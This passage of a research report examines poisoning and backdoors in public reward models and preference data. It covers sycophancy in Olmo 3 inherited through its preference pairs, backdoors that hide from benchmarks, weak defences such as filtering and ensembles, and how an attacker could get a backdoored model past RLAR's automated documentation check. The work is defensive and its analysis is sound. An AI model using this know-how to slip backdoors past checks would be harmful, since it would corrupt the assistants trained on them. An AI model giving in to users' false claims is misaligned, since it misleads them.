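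The preference data contained no obvious examples of such behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, usually correctly. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was the preferred one only about 11% of the time. A reader of the examples would probably have concluded that they discouraged sycophancy.

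The cause was the pairing of preferred responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, which made up about half of the data. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. If one model always writes the preferred responses and another always writes the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(response) = ln(p_preferred / p_rejected),

where p_preferred and p_rejected are the probabilities that each model would write that response. DPO therefore pushes the policy towards whatever distinguishes the two models, including habits that don't show in any single answer.

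Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' rates. A policy trained on the Qwen pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

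Six related training methods that contrast good and bad responses had at least as strong an effect as DPO. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase. The experiments tested only one kind of sycophancy, in policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it may not spread the same way in larger assistants.

This was not an attack, but it is relevant to where poisoning could enter. The unwanted trait came from a public model that wrote training examples, and no reward model scored anything at that stage. Checking only reward models for tampering would have missed it.

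### Finding and removing the damage

Rando and Tramèr's results show why a reward model's benchmark accuracy is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with it. A benchmark consists of ordinary prompts, and a backdoor changes scores only when its cue appears. Even when the cue appears in the test data, an average can hide most of its effect from a tester who doesn't already suspect it. When Wang and colleagues tied longer answers to one common kind of question, the reward model's safety accuracy on those questions was 60.2%, compared with 71.0% for an untampered model, but it stayed at about 70% on all other questions.

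Checking the labels by hand could also miss poisoning. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF, so a reviewer could easily mistake a few per cent of dishonest labels for ordinary disagreement.

Another approach is to look inside the reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 16,384 features, they identified 32 that clearly related to safety. The one that best separated safe responses from unsafe ones was active on content that promoted harm or discrimination. Features like this give some idea of why a response scored badly.

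Shi and colleagues then used the features to find the preference pairs that mattered most for safety, and reversed their labels. Reversing just 0.5% of the labels lowered the smaller reward model's safety score on RewardBench from 92.3% to 83.1%, and reversing 5% lowered it to 71.8%. Its score on ordinary chat hardly changed. Reversing the same number of labels at random had almost no effect on safety. A developer who checked only chat scores would miss the damage, but a safety benchmark would reveal it because the damage doesn't depend on a secret cue.

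The same features can also help clean the training data. Removing the 4% of pairs that looked least useful for safety raised the smaller model's safety score to 94.2% and the larger one's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing more didn't help further, perhaps because it also discarded rare but informative examples. The team cleaned ordinary noisy data, not poisoned data. It trained no policies and didn't look for a backdoor in a finished reward model.

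Simpler filters have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fit least well, expecting bad labels to be among them. The share of prompts with longer answers fell only from 73% to 65%, and harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably removed some honest comparisons that were difficult but useful for safety.

*GREAT* tested six defences on a 1-billion-parameter policy trained on data that was 10% poisoned. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 76% of requests with unfamiliar wording. With five of the defences, it still succeeded on 70% to 75%. The team also asked GPT-5.2 to audit the training data. The model found more of the poisoned examples, and raised fewer false alarms, when its instructions described what the attack looked like, but a defender wouldn't normally know that.

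Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in Olmo 3 by filtering its preference data. They scored how much each pair contributed to sycophancy, using a method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour, but removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs didn't reduce it. In a separate test, a random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so there was no small set of bad examples to find. They suggest addressing the cause instead, by choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the preferred and rejected responses.

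The most effective defence for judges was model merging, which averages the weights of separately trained models to dilute a backdoor in one of them. Tong and colleagues found that it reduced their attack's success rate to almost zero without harming the judge's ordinary accuracy. It was also the best of the six defences in *GREAT*, but lowered the attack's success rate only from 76% to 53%. Merging requires models with compatible weights, at least one of which must be free of the backdoor.

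Developers can also combine the scores of several reward models. In the four-response example, suppose the developer adds two sound reward models to the tampered one and averages the three scores. The harmful response's bonus shrinks from 2.0 to about 0.67, which is below the 0.8 it needs to beat the group's mean. Its advantage falls from +1.52 to about −0.35. Taking the median of the three scores would remove the bonus.

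This calculation assumes that the other two models are sound. The experiments described above each trained their policies against a single reward model, so they don't show how well such an ensemble would work in practice. Three models trained on the same poisoned preferences could all add the bonus, and averaging would then offer no protection. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, for instance, were all trained on the same data.

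Baumgärtner and colleagues found some direct support for using independent data sources. They had a clean reward model choose among responses from a policy trained on poisoned data. The reward model seldom chose responses with the planted opinion until most of the available responses contained it. They therefore recommend either getting the reward model's data from a trusted source or using different sources for the reward model and for supervised fine-tuning.

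### A tampered checkpoint in several teams' hands

Almost all of these experiments begin with poisoned data and follow it through a single training process. They don't test the case that matters most for the concentration of poisoning risk, in which several teams download the same tampered reward model and use it to train different policies.

The evidence on whether reward models concentrate poisoning risk is mixed. A reward model's publisher controls all of its data and weights, and in the experiments on judges, that much control did far more damage than adding a few bad examples. But the publisher doesn't control the policies, the prompts or the penalty for drift, and Rando and Tramèr's results and *Best-of-Venom* suggest that these can stop a corrupted score from having any effect. Prompts are a weaker safeguard if teams take them from well-known public datasets, as Amazon did with HH-RLHF,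 because an attacker could guess the prompts.

The closest match is *When the World Lies* (2026), which studies world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. The attacker plants a backdoor in a world model, publishes the weights and then has no further access. The victim downloads the model and uses it to train or run a controller, and the attacker can't influence the victim's goal, data or tests. A team that downloads a reward model is in the same position, but a world model supplies predictions instead of rewards, so these results can't replace a test of reward models.

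Existing checks on downloads wouldn't rule out poisoning. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has introduced digital signatures and automatic vulnerability scans, although few publishers use them. A signature can confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher's training data were clean.

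A direct test would use one reward model with a known, harmless backdoor to train several policies that differ in base model, prompts and safety training, then repeat the same runs with a clean copy of the reward model. The number of policies that picked up the planted behaviour would show how far it can spread from a single bad checkpoint.

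## How concentrated the reuse of public reward models is

A tampered reward model can affect many assistants only if many developers train with it. Nobody keeps a register of which reward models developers use, so the evidence must come from download counts on Hugging Face and from research papers that name their reward models. Both are poor substitutes for a list of training runs, and their results differ.

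### What the download counters show

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) gives the most clearly dated download figures. In the 30 days to 27 July 2026, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a first-generation Skywork model, had 77,305 downloads, ArmoRM had 42,101, and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had 84. INF-ORM scores higher on RewardBench than the other two but is almost nine times their size.

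Ghazaryan and Dönmez chose five models to test for social bias, partly for their popularity, so their counts leave out other public reward models. Stored copies of other model pages fill some of the gaps. The largest Llama version of Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 had 50,979 downloads in a month, and the Qwen version that Amazon used had 7,998. LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, a reward model designed to estimate its own uncertainty, had 62,006. OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, a small model from an early open-source chatbot project, still had 36,122, although its makers suspected that a surface pattern in one synthetic dataset revealed which answers were preferred.

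Two older models have smaller counts. The original version of the first-generation Skywork model has about 12,000, according to *Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B*, a listing by the software vendor Mixpeek. FsfairX, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues name as the starting point for ArmoRM in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, had about 2,110.

| Reward model | Publisher | Base model | Downloads in a month | Date of count or copy |
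|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork | Llama 3.1 | 77,305 | July 2026 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 | 62,006 | July 2026 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork | Llama 3.1 | 50,979 | January 2026 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 42,101 | July 2026 |
| DeBERTa v3 large v2 | OpenAssistant | DeBERTa | 36,122 | May 2026 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (original) | Skywork | Llama 3.1 | about 12,000 | July 2026 |
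| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork | Qwen3 | 7,998 | February 2026 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | FsfairX | Llama 3 | about 2,110 | May 2026 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM | InternLM2 | 634 | July 2026 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | OpenBMB | Mistral | 437 | July 2026 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | INF Tech | Llama 3.1 | 84 | July 2026 |

The table omits the Tülu, Nemotron and PKU reward models, for which there is no comparable count. It also mixes counts from different months, which matters more for some models than others. RLHFlow's ArmoRM had about 16,500 downloads in a 2024 count and about two and a half times that in July 2026. InternLM had 649 in early 2025 and almost the same number a year and a half later.

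Skywork claims a larger number. The press release *skyworkrewardv2 leading the new milestone for opensource reward models* (Barchart, 2025) reports over 750,000 downloads of the first generation's models and data in nine months. That is about 83,000 a month, which fits the later counts reasonably well.

### Why a download isn't a training run

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, measures adoption mainly by Hugging Face downloads. Downloads only loosely measure the adoption of reward models, because people download them for many reasons. For example, Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran 27 reward models and preference-trained policies on test pairs without training anything on the scores.

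Software also downloads models automatically. CAMEL-AI's *SkyworkRewardModel*, part of a library for building AI agents, fetches a Skywork model from Hugging Face when a programmer uses it. SGLang's *Reward Models*, a documentation page for a popular tool for running models, uses the v0.2 Skywork model as its example of a Llama reward model, and anyone who tries the example adds to the download count. An automated test that starts on a clean machine every night could add 30 downloads a month without training a policy.

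The download counter can also miss important uses. A company can download a reward model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to train every later assistant. InternLM needed no public download to train InternLM2-Chat with its own reward model.

Hugging Face's records of model families don't show which assistants were trained with a given reward model. *The ATOM Report* traces derivative models through a tag that names the parent whose weights a developer fine-tuned. A policy trained on a reward model's scores doesn't contain that model's weights, so the reward model isn't its parent. A search for the descendants of a tampered Skywork checkpoint would therefore find other reward models but not the assistants trained with it.

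Citation counts are no better as a measure of reuse. Ghazaryan and Dönmez list 417 citations for the InternLM2 report, 400 for ArmoRM and 318 for Skywork. But the InternLM2 report covers a family of language models, and many people who cite it may never have used the reward model, which had 634 downloads.

### A number for concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

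H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Suppose ten training projects use four reward models, and the split is 6, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so

H = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42.

An even split among the four models would give an index of 0.25, and the index would be 1 if all ten projects used the same model. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular models that would produce the same value. For 0.42 that is about 2.4, so reuse is about as concentrated as it would be with two or three equally popular models.

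For the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez counted on the same day, Skywork has a 64% share and ArmoRM has 35%, which gives a concentration index of 0.53. The index for all eleven models in the table is 0.18. Most of the difference comes from adding URM, the OpenAssistant model and Skywork-Reward-V2, so the index depends heavily on which models are included.

How concentrated the reuse is depends even more on what counts as the same model. Four of the eleven checkpoints come from Skywork, and several of the others share a base model or training data with them.

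| Downloads grouped by | Index | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| Preference data, with Skywork's two generations separate | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Preference data, with Skywork's two generations together | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Publisher | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Base-model family | 0.73 | 1.4 |

Skywork alone has 51% of the downloads. When the models are grouped by data, INF-ORM goes with Skywork because INF Tech took Skywork's corrected first-generation pairs and had GPT-4o rate how much better each preferred response was. ArmoRM goes with FsfairX because it was fine-tuned from that model. Skywork's two generations could arguably be treated as one, since Liu and colleagues used the first-generation set as the seed for the second. URM is counted as independent, but if it also descends from Skywork's data, the index by data rises to 0.56.

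Reward models built on Llama 3 and 3.1 account for 85% of the downloads, which explains the very high index for base models. That index is the least relevant to a tampered reward model, because changing Skywork's weights does not change ArmoRM's. It would matter if someone had tampered with Llama itself.

The missing models could also change the estimate. One more publisher with 50,000 monthly downloads would lower the publisher index from 0.34 to 0.27. The downloads therefore suggest moderate concentration in one publisher, but the degree is very uncertain.

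### Which reward models researchers train with

Papers are better evidence than downloads in one respect, because they report what the researchers did with the model. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) combined policies already trained on other rewards to try to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. They trained policies on six members of the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and on ArmoRM's separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also used other public reward models, including a set of ten from different groups.

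Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, built a system in which AI agents choose a reward for each training prompt. It starts with a Skywork model as its general-purpose reward. Four of the five baselines in their main comparison were also downloadable reward models: two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, Skywork's generative judge, and Seed-X, which the team chose for its multilingual ability. The fifth was GPT-5. Even the hand-designed reward system used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score conversation.

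Three more projects from 2026 trained policies on a scalar reward model that somebody else had built. Amazon's Rufus-Air and the experiments by Weng and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2, while Baldo and colleagues used the LitBench model for stories. Across the five projects, four used Skywork-Reward-V2, and ArmoRM, Seed-X and LitBench had one use each. The index by publisher is

(4² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 7² = 19 / 49 = 0.39.

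This leaves out the ten varied models in *PoEM*. If none of them came from a publisher already on the list, adding one use for each would lower the index to 0.10. But then one deliberately diverse experiment would outweigh the other four projects, which doesn't seem right either. Counting by project is simpler. Skywork-Reward-V2 appeared in four of the five projects, and no other scalar model appeared in more than one. However, five projects are a small, non-random sample.

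Most of this use was also in research experiments. Hamidieh and colleagues mainly trained policies with 0.6 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues trained ones with 8 billion to compare rewards. A backdoor in those policies would spoil an experiment but probably wouldn't reach the public. However, the Skywork-Reward-V2 family has two documented uses in serious assistants. Rufus-Air is a full recipe for a large assistant, and the first Apertus is a public release. The two come from different countries and are built on different base models. Closed developers could be using the family in many more assistants or in none.

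Licences affect where a reward model can be reused. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the kind of harm score used in Safe RLHF, has a non-commercial licence, so a company can't simply use it to train a product. The Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 allow commercial use. A reward model that is popular in research but has a restrictive licence is therefore less of a danger to deployed assistants than one would expect from its downloads.

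### Preference data that outsiders can't audit

Skywork hasn't released the 26 million preference pairs behind its second-generation reward models, but Liu and colleagues say the pairs came from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. Outsiders can inspect those sources but can't see which pairs the team kept or which labels it changed.

The first, human-guided stage produced about 1 million pairs over eight rounds, so nearly all of the final set came from the automatic stage. In that stage, the team's best reward model scored each pair from the public sources. If the model confidently agreed with the existing label, the pair went into the training set without another check. This is a sensible way to save effort on millions of easy examples, but a reward model that has already learned a false preference from poisoned data will confidently approve more pairs with the same fault.

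Skywork also published an experimental model trained on all 40 million pairs, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in about a third of them. It averages 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the ordinary version. The swaps therefore seem to have corrected many bad labels, although Liu and colleagues recommend the model only for research and other non-production work. The RankPoison attack also swapped labels, which made a policy's answers longer. Outsiders cannot check Skywork's swaps without the data.

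Because the data is private, developers also find it harder to reduce their dependence on the checkpoint. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading recipe to their own base model, and INF Tech did something similar with Skywork's public first-generation pairs. Its 70-billion-parameter model scored 95.0% on RewardBench, above the Skywork model it learned from. Repeating this with the second generation would require collecting and cleaning tens of millions of pairs again, so most teams will just download the weights.

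### A fault that spread by accident

Skywork's first preference dataset shows how a fault can spread through public data. It had about 80,000 pairs, some of them from a public synthetic dataset called magpie-ultra. Skywork later removed 4,957 of the magpie-ultra pairs because they shared long runs of words with test prompts in RewardBench. A reward model trained on the original set had been trained on text from the test prompts, so its RewardBench score was not a fair measure of how it would do on new prompts.

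Skywork released a corrected dataset and a retrained model, both labelled v0.2, and put a prominent notice on the model's page. The correction then spread through reuse, as the fault had. INF Tech built its dataset from v0.2, and Liu and colleagues used v0.2 as the seed for the second generation.

The original model is still in use, however. Mixpeek's listing gives it about 12,000 downloads a month in July 2026, around 13% of the combined total for the two versions. Some of those downloads may come from researchers repeating old experiments, and others from scripts that nobody has updated. This fault inflated a test score and probably did little harm to policies. A backdoor could do more harm, and the publisher's correction would not reach anyone whose script still downloaded the old file.

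The overlap was detectable because both the training pairs and the RewardBench prompts were public, so a simple program could search them for shared phrases. Nobody outside Skywork can run the same search on the 26 million pairs used to train the second generation.

### No known malicious checkpoint

None of the studies, recipes or model pages discussed so far documents a public reward model that someone deliberately poisoned before release. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of these works weren't designed to find one, and a backdoor triggered by a secret cue wouldn't show up on the benchmarks that publishers usually report.

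Newer training systems could help such a checkpoint spread. In *RLAR*, when no existing reward suits a prompt, an agent searches Hugging Face for a reward model of up to 10 billion parameters, downloads it and writes the code to run it. This should reduce dependence on Skywork. But before accepting the model, the system checks only whether the agent's description matches the model's own documentation. An attacker could pass this check by publishing a working reward model with an honest-looking page and a hidden cue, without having to persuade any developer to choose it.

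### Have shared judges replaced shared reward models?

Developers who stop using public scalar models often turn to Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Of the seven developers in the earlier comparison of recipes, two used a Skywork reward model. Four used Qwen somewhere in their rewards or preference data, counting Amazon, whose Skywork checkpoint began as a Qwen model.

Research on chat and writing looks similar. Qwen models supplied or checked rewards in *MatrixReward*, *RankBuffer*, *EvoRS*, *Writing-Zero* and *RLMR*, among others. So dependence on Qwen is at least as broad as dependence on Skywork, and probably broader among developers of full assistants.

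This is a different kind of dependence, though. "Qwen" covers many checkpoints from several generations, and tampering with Qwen3-32B wouldn't alter Qwen2.5-72B. NVIDIA also gave its judges a great deal of further training. A general model has far more users than a reward model, so more people could notice strange behaviour. However, Alibaba controls the training of the whole family, and a fault in shared pretraining data could reach several versions at once.

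Olmo 3 is the best evidence that a trait can pass from one model to another through preference data, without a shared reward model. Its extra sycophancy came from preference pairs generated by Qwen models.

Some researchers rely on a closed model instead. In *RLAR*, GPT-5 ran the agents, wrote missing reference answers and graded the chat and translation results. Feng and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as the reward in place of their own system, and it did better on chat. GPT-5 had an advantage there because it was grading policies trained on its own rewards. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights, and if its provider changes or withdraws it, they can't repeat the experiment.

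### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Building many reward models from the same model is dangerous only to the extent that they share faults. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) directly tests one way they could come to share them. It uses reward models to score every token in their vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then examines the highest- and lowest-scoring words. Reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma showed different value biases. The same differences were already present in the probabilities that the underlying models gave to words before they were turned into reward models.

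The study also trained new reward models on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data, and the inherited biases remained. This suggests that a developer can't remove a base model's biases just by choosing different preference data. It also makes the 85% share of Llama models in the download table seem more important, at least for ordinary biases.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found shared faults as well. One of their tests gives a reward model a sentence about a person and compares a stereotypical continuation with one that goes against the stereotype. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 clearly preferred the stereotype for gender and none preferred the opposite. For race, the models varied more, and the base-model family predicted the result better than the RewardBench score. The link between RewardBench score and avoiding racial stereotypes disappeared when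 they compared models only within the same family.

But closely related models can also differ. A second test used sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash" and changed only the pronoun. The first-generation Skywork model preferred the female version to the male one in 27% of 240 pairs. INF-ORM, which comes from the same base family and was trained on nearly the same preference pairs, preferred the female version in 47%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that this bias depends largely on the individual training run. Prompt wording also affected the results. When they added an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, Skywork's preference for male versions shrank by more than half on their scale.

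Feng and colleagues provide a rough test of whether reward models' errors overlap in general. On RewardBench 2, the best single model scored 87.19%, and averaging the scores of leading models raised that only to 87.44%. If the models were about equally good and their errors were independent, the errors would often cancel out and the gain would be larger. Choosing the most suitable model for each prompt reached 90.44%, so the models had different strengths that simple averaging made little use of.

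Policies trained on different rewards may be more alike than the rewards are. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 copies of a small Qwen model on different programmatic rewards, such as formality, readability and varied vocabulary. The changes in the policies' response probabilities had about half as many effective directions as the rewards. If learned rewards behave the same way, training one policy on Skywork and another on ArmoRM would give less variety than a comparison of the two reward models suggests.

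These studies show that biases from a base model can appear across the family of models built on it, while some quirks appear in only one checkpoint. None of the studies included a planted backdoor, and a backdoor learned from shared preference data could follow either pattern.

### What the remedies cost

Pinning a version is the easiest precaution. The developer records the exact revision of the reward model and loads only that one, so nobody can replace the file unnoticed between two training runs. Pinning also protects against changes to any code that comes with the weights. InternLM2's reward model, for example, won't load unless the user agrees to run its publisher's code. But pinning doesn't remove a fault that was there from the start, and it also blocks corrections. A team that had pinned Skywork's original model would still be using the contaminated version unless someone read the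 notice.

Adding a second scalar reward model takes more compute, though usually little compared with the rest of training. Finding one with a different origin is harder. The Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 use different base models but were trained on the same preference data. ArmoRM comes from a different publisher but is also based on Llama, and Skywork used ArmoRM's scores to select some of the preference pairs for its first-generation models.

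InternLM2 is more independent, with its own base model and 2.4 million preference pairs, but it is also weaker. Its 20-billion-parameter version scores 56.3% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1% for the best standard Skywork model. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test, the 7-billion-parameter version ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, far more often than any of the other four models. An explicit instruction to continue the text mostly fixed this. A developer who adds such a model for security may still have to accept worse rewards.

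The two scores also need a common scale before anyone can combine them. In the pronoun test, changing only the gender moved Eurus's score by an average of 27 points and ArmoRM's by 0.002, so ArmoRM would have almost no effect on a plain average of the two.

Even on a common scale, averaging two models' scores may not be enough. In the earlier example with four responses, averaging with one sound model would cut the harmful response's bonus from 2.0 to 1.0, still above the 0.8 needed for training to reinforce it. Taking the lower of the two scores would remove the bonus, but it would also penalize a good response whenever either model wrongly gave it a low score.

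The developer could instead train on one model and treat disagreement with the other as a possible sign of poisoning. But unpoisoned reward models also disagree often. If two models each pick the better response 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, which is too many for a person to investigate. It would be more practical to look for a word or topic on which the gap between the models is unusually large. This might reveal a cue that appears in enough of the training prompts.

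An independent check after training tests the finished policy, so it can also catch problems that came from preference data or a judge. A simple example is Amazon's use of Claude as a grader. A stronger test would be to train a second policy with an unrelated reward model and compare the two policies' answers, though this requires another training run. Either check could expose a policy that praises one company or flatters its users, but would probably miss a backdoor whose cue never appears in the test prompts.

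Developers could list the exact reward models and judges used in training on Hugging Face model pages with almost no extra effort, since those pages already list the parent of a fine-tuned model. This wouldn't prevent poisoning, but if someone found a bad checkpoint, the developers and users of the affected assistants could find out.
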